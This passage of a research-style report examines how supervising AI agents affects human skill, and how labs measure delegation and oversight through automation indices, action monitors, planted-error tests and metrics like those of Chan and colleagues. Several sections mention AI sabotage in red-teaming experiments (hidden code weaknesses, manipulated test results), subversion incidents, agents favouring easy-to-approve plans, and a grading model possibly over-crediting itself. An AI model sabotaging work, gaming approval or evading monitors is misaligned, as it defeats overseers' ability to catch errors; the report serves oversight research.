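| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

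The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did at most 25 examinations after AI, and the patients in that group also differed between phases. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors kept up their unaided detection rates after AI arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, finds this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues note that the doctors might have improved anyway over three years.

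### Programmers learning a new library

The doctors had mostly learned their skill before AI arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them from the start. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. All could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant that was able to write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

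The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the available points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to find errors by getting stuck. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

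Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
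| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first three groups learned about as much as people without AI, or more. All three tried to understand the library, whether or not the AI wrote the code. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores. Bainbridge similarly wondered in 1983 whether operators would learn less about a plant from displays so clear that they didn't have to think.

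These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the AI. Someone who asks why code works may be a more curious programmer who would have scored well anyway. An experiment would have to assign people to these ways of working to find out whether asking questions causes the better scores.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students twice, and the 26 who had worked without AI remembered more both times. At the second test, 41% of those who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those who had not. Forgetting code that an AI wrote is not surprising, and a reviewer can always reread it. Shen and Tamkin's questions about errors are closer to what supervision requires, but their participants used a chat assistant.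 Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents leave people less to do, but they did not test this.

### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents do less of the reasoning that supervision depends on, and that newcomers may never learn it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, companies train agents on those approvals, and the training favours plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right.

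They propose six kinds of support:

- Friction: people record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind.
- Decision design: agents ask only about decisions that need human judgement, and present related actions together for review.
- Monitoring: companies plant errors and track whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same.
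- Training: people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and learn which errors to expect and how to notice their own attention slipping.
- Scheduling: people take breaks, work in shifts and rotate between tasks, or between aided and unaided versions of the same task.
- Role design: reviewers know the subject, don't benefit from approving the work, and have no targets that reward speed.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge their performance. They also call for more research on whether the supports work.

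Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence, which includes developers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The colonoscopy and programming studies don't settle the question either, because the doctors were doing the examinations themselves and the programmers were learning something new. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents and measure how many errors they catch.

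### Skills that can lapse and skills that practice builds

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because syntax mistakes are easy to correct with an AI query or web search. In comments on the Polish colonoscopy study collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert said that a fall in unaided skill may not matter if AI finds more cancers overall, but that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. In the Norwegian results, experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so if their own skill declined, the AI might not make up for it.

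Bainbridge's analysis suggests a way to tell which skills a supervisor needs to keep. If a plant can be shut down cheaply, it can shut down automatically when something fails, and nobody has to be able to run it by hand. An aircraft can't shut down in flight. Most purchasing is closer to the plant. If the agent breaks down, the manager can usually wait a day or ask a colleague, so it is safe for the manager to become slower at filling in contracts. But the manager still needs the skills to recognise a bad contract when the agent appears to be working normally.

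Another reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that supervision is a separate skill that people learn by doing it. Their paper considers a similar objection, that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but argues that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent as it carries out a long plan. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often per turn than newcomers, but nobody has shown that they catch more mistakes.

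Practice also requires feedback, and reviewers get little of it on the errors they miss. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. A manager whose agent makes many mistakes may likewise become good at finding them, but loses this practice as the agent improves.

Training with AI can also build skills, at least in some settings. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, and the inexperienced Norwegian doctors kept no significant gain once AI was removed. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 54 people learned programming with one of three AI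 assistants and then had to solve problems alone. Those whose assistant came with a workbench for running and fixing code learned the most. The trial shows that an assistant's design matters, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any of the three worked better than ordinary study.

### Which remedies have evidence

The oldest remedy is to have people regularly do the work without automation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators would have welcomed this. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual control.

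No study here tested unaided work as a remedy for skill loss, but the Polish centres offer indirect evidence. Their doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. The Norwegian doctors, who stopped using AI altogether, performed about as well as before. Longer unaided stretches may therefore work better than switching back and forth, though neither study compared the two. Mitchell and colleagues' version of rotation includes moving people between aided and unaided work, so it might relieve fatigue without preserving skill.

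Some evidence from industrial plants supports the use of simulators. Bainbridge cites research in which simple pictures of a control panel were enough to train people to recognise some kinds of fault. This did not prepare them for unknown faults, and for those Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies. A company could train buyers on old contracts, some with planted errors, and show them immediately what they missed.

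Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors in live work carries the same risk unless the company promptly tells reviewers which errors were tests, as airports do when they show screeners false images.

Researchers have also begun to test ways of adding friction to AI use. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant because of feedback that encouraged them to reflect on it. Delegating less doesn't necessarily preserve a skill, however, and *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) measured skill more directly. One group of novices had to explain the AI's code before they could add it to their program. The experimenters then switched off the AI for everyone, planted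 a fault and gave participants 30 minutes to repair it by hand.

Some unaided work is cheap enough for the purchasing manager to try without waiting for better evidence. In the cost model, writing a contract by hand costs $180 more than reviewing the agent's draft, so writing every tenth contract by hand adds $18 to the average cost. The practice pays for itself if it prevents the manager's catch rate from falling from 60% to below about 58%. Writing every tenth batch of routine emails by hand would add about $6 to an average cost of $1, and the manager hardly needs the skill it would maintain because nobody reviews those emails.

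Writing one contract in ten by hand may turn out to be too little practice. If the manager starts catching a smaller share of the errors planted in tests, they should write more contracts by hand.

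## Measuring how much has been delegated and how much is supervised

A company that wants to know whether its buyers still catch errors has to keep records. The easiest figures to collect are the hours the AI agents ran, the number of orders they drafted and how seldom anyone stopped them, but none of these shows whether anyone would have noticed a mistake. Useful records separately track how much work the AI does, how much it can decide without asking, and how effective the supervision is, because any of these can change while the others stay the same. For example, a purchasing manager can have the agent draft twice as many contracts under the same limits, or the same number under looser limits, and in either case may check them better or worse than before.

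### What each measure can show

| Quantity | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | Share of tasks at each delegation level | Rises when the AI does extra tasks that nobody did before |
| | Agent hours per human hour | Includes hours in which an agent was stuck or repeating itself |
| Latitude | Time or actions between human inputs | Rises when tasks get longer |
| | Actions the agent may take without approval | Covers what the agent may do, not what it does |
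| Supervision | Intervention rate | Falls when the agent improves and also when people stop looking |
| | Share of output that people read | An open document may have nobody reading it |
| | Catch rate on planted errors | Applies only to errors like the planted ones |

The share of tasks done by AI is hard to interpret because AI also adds tasks. In the 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. Suppose a team used to do 100 tasks a month by hand, and an agent now does 29 of those plus 11 new ones. The agent's share is 40 of 111 tasks, or 36%, but it has taken over only 29% of the original tasks.

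Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude's sessions at Anthropic consist mostly of waiting for a person, so session length is a poor measure of how much freedom an agent has. Counting the actions an agent takes between human inputs avoids this problem.

Hochstein explains that Wilmers and colleagues used the average amount of text per session to estimate how long staff would need to read their agents' output. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much anyone read. A company could record how long each document stays open. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word contract takes eight minutes to read, so a buyer who had it open for one minute probably read about an eighth of it. But having it open for eight minutes doesn't show that the buyer read it all, because they may have been on the phone for some of that time.

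The intervention rate is easy to collect because software can log it automatically, but it is hard to interpret. A fall from 12% to 6% could mean that the agent makes half as many errors or that people notice half as many, and logging the interventions in more detail won't show which.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report the share of their research and development done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power.

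For the first of these, Anthropic uses its R&D Automation Index, which grades work on six levels, from work people do alone to work AI does with full autonomy. At level 3 Claude collaborates with a person, and at level 4 it leads the work under human supervision. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean account of the proposal, gives the results for August. Claude led 26% of the work at level 4, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, so more than 64% was at level 3. In February, according to Anthropic, Claude had led less than 1%.

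The index combines how far the AI leads, given as a level, with the percentage of work that has reached that level. It does not measure the quality of supervision. The supervisor of a level 4 project could have rerun the main experiment or only skimmed the summary.

Any index of this kind also depends on what the company samples. Suppose Claude leads 26 out of 100 tasks, and those take an hour each while the other 74 take four hours each. Claude then leads only 8% of the work measured in hours. A sample of agent transcripts would overstate the AI's share because it would leave out work that produces no transcript, such as a whiteboard argument about which experiment to run.

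### Grading by the company's own models

Anthropic's models do the grading, so Claude judges how much of the work Claude led. It may give itself too much credit. It may also underestimate the researcher's contribution, because a transcript shows every step the agent took but not the week of thought that may have gone into the researcher's two sentences.

Changing the grader can also make the work appear to have changed. If a company graded February's work with one model and August's with a newer one, part of any rise could come from the newer model being more likely to answer "level 4" for the same work. Regrading some of February's work with the newer model would show how much.

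In a separate analysis of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared a model's labels with automatic records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. Such records can confirm that code changed, but not who led the work. To check that, researchers could grade a random sample of their own projects without seeing the model's grades. Anthropic would have to correct for chance agreement, because a grader that always answered "level 3" would match more than 64% of the August grades.

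However, the researchers work for the same company, so 박정환 says outside verification needs, among other things, a shared method and a check of the grading model by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

The public can learn from outside evaluators only what they are allowed to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore rely on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, which is better than relying on the company alone, but they can't check the reasoning.

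### What a monitor's figures leave out

Anthropic's oversight figures cover agents on its internal systems. About 30,000 agents were active at once on its most-used platform alone, according to 박정환. In August, an automated monitor checked every action the agents took, the company blocked 0.002% of those actions, and people reviewed only about 50 cases a week.

The block rate is ambiguous in the same way as the intervention rate. Blocking 0.002% means stopping one action in 50,000. If one action in 50,000 was harmful, the monitor may have caught them all, but if one in 10,000 was harmful, it caught at most a fifth. To tell which is the case, outsiders would need to know how often the monitor detects known misbehaviour. 박정환 also lists this detection rate as a requirement for verification, along with independent attempts to get harmful actions past the monitor.

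### Oversight capacity, demand and the gap between them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a more detailed way to measure supervision. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. The oversight gap is the difference between that demand and the oversight people actually carry out.

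Suppose a company's contracts need 60 hours of review a week, and its buyers have 100 hours available but spend only 20 on review. They leave 40 hours of needed review undone despite having time for it. Hiring another buyer would not close this gap unless the buyers also had a reason to review more.

Automation could narrow or widen the gap between how much work is delegated and how much is supervised. It can free staff to check work and leave detailed logs of what an agent did. It can also produce more work to check and leave people with less of the hands-on knowledge they need to find errors.

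Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. These seven bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What the company records | What it tracks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming experiments | Share of deliberate sabotage that the oversight system detects in tests | Capacity | Less realistic than live work |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Capacity and oversight achieved | Changes for many unrelated reasons |
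| Time allocation | Time spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Oversight achieved | Misses mental effort |
| Retrospectives | Defects in AI output, the review it had, and when the defects came to light | Oversight achieved and demand | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | Oversight achieved and demand | Relies on subjective answers |
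| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage real work or hide misbehaviour | Demand | Undetected attempts go uncounted |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | Demand | Omits how often AI takes them |

In a red-teaming experiment, researchers instruct an AI to sabotage work in a copy of the company's systems, for example by inserting a hidden weakness into code or manipulating test results, and count how often the usual checks catch it. This is a planted-error test of the whole oversight system, including its software. It does not show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to. Chan and colleagues also classify it as a measure of capacity, because people and monitors that can catch sabotage in an experiment may not do so in daily work.

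The retrospectives use errors that nobody planted. The company records whether each defect was found during review, after review but before the work went into use, or after it went into use. If buyers find 30 defects during review and another 10 turn up afterwards, the catch rate is at most 75%, and lower if any defects remain undiscovered. The company could also compare the defects that turn up after a quick glance with those that turn up after a detailed audit, but if buyers save audits for the riskiest contracts, the audits may look useless. Randomly assigning some contracts to each kind of review would avoid this.

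Chan and colleagues consider time allocation, permission lists and surveys on high-stakes decisions the most feasible ways to start tracking oversight, and the retrospectives the most laborious. A company that starts with the most feasible measures will know how long people spent reviewing well before it knows whether they caught anything. Companies may also publish their results selectively, since they have more reason to disclose a high detection rate than a low one.

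### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI published figures on its own research in the same month as Anthropic, and most of them measure the amount of work. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

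Anthropic's figure of six agent hours per human hour covers the whole company and leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, while OpenAI's 3.1 covers its research organisation, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic delegates twice as much. Spending is an even rougher measure, because it rises when a researcher reruns a failed task and falls when prices are cut, though neither changes how much work gets done.

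On latitude, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. One of these research tasks might be at level 3 or 4 of Anthropic's index, depending on who planned it.

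OpenAI also sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, using a framework from the research group Epoch AI. The phases describe the kind of work, such as choosing a research direction, while Anthropic's levels describe who leads it, so neither can be converted into the other. A company that graded every phase by level would learn, for example, whether agents lead the coding but only assist with choosing what to study.

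The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. Pogorelec reports that the rise coincided with wider use of Codex and an increase in available computing power, so we can't attribute all of it to delegation.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update under the same main title, groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. They include agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time, what they think of AI, and how many lines of code they change. None of the headings covers how many of the agents' errors people catch. The omission is understandable in an account of research speed, but readers can follow the growth of delegation at OpenAI much more closely than the quality of supervision.

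### How far self-reports can be wrong

Companies often ask staff how much time AI saves them, and the answers can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. After the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

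For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers would have expected to spend 76 minutes with AI, remembered spending 80, and actually spent 119. A manager who used the remembered time in the cost model would record a saving of 20 minutes, although the task took 19 minutes longer with AI.

In August 2025 METR began a larger follow-up with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both results were compatible with no change. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and those may have been the tasks where AI helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each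 task took.

So a company can't use the two trials to correct its own surveys. Chan and colleagues note that people may overestimate a tool's benefit while it is new and underestimate it once they expect more. To measure the time saved, a company has to time similar tasks with and without AI, and its staff may resist working without it.

Small surveys have nonetheless supported important conclusions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Another version of METR's review (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small size and the way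 it framed the questions.

People can also mean different things by "productivity". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate of how large a gain would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, if that means people do the same work five times faster. Asking survey respondents how much faster they finish a particular task would avoid part of this confusion.

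### One team over two months

A hypothetical purchasing team shows how the measures fit together. Its four buyers handle 500 orders a month. In April they have the agent draft twice as many orders as in March and let it work longer before it checks with them. A buyer still reviews every draft before the order goes out.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Orders drafted by the agent | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |
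| Median run between human inputs | 4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Total review time | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Review time per draft | 9 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Drafts in which buyers corrected an error | 24 (12%) | 24 (6%) |

The agent now does more work with more latitude, and the correction rate has halved. The manager may think that the agent has improved and its drafts need less review time. But the agent may be as unreliable as before, with buyers missing more of its errors because they have half as long to review each draft. The same buyers reviewed the drafts in both months, so a change of staff can't explain the difference.

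The company had started planting errors in early March. It puts one in each of one in ten drafts, chosen at random, and models them on mistakes the agent has made before, such as a wrong quantity or an outdated price. Software removes any planted error before the order goes out, and the buyer then learns about it. The company keeps the share at one in ten because changing how common errors are could itself change the catch rate.

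In March the buyers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If they caught the same share of the agent's own errors, the 24 they corrected came from a total of 40, and the other 16 went out as faulty orders. Any estimate of the April total depends on whether the catch rate held.

| | March | April, if buyers still catch 60% | April, if buyers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts with an error | 40 (20%) | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) |
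| Corrected | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Missed | 16 | 16 | 56 |

In April the buyers caught 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. The agent had not improved, and more than three times as many faulty orders were going out. If the buyers had caught 24 of the 40, the same fall in corrections would have been good news, and the manager could have considered giving the agent more work.

These numbers are small, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty if the buyers' true catch rate had stayed the same. The April result is also compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. At 45%, the agent would have improved somewhat, with errors in about 53 drafts, but about 29 faulty orders would still have gone out. With only about ten planted errors per buyer in April, the company can't rank the buyers fairly. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used one planted command per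 tester, so it also measured the group rather than individuals.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. To check, the company can have a second buyer thoroughly re-examine 40 randomly chosen agent-drafted orders that went out in April. If the catch rate really fell to 30%, about six of them should contain an error, compared with one or two if it stayed at 60%. If the second buyer finds only one, the planted errors were probably harder to spot than the agent's own, and the company should plant more realistic ones in May before blaming the buyers.
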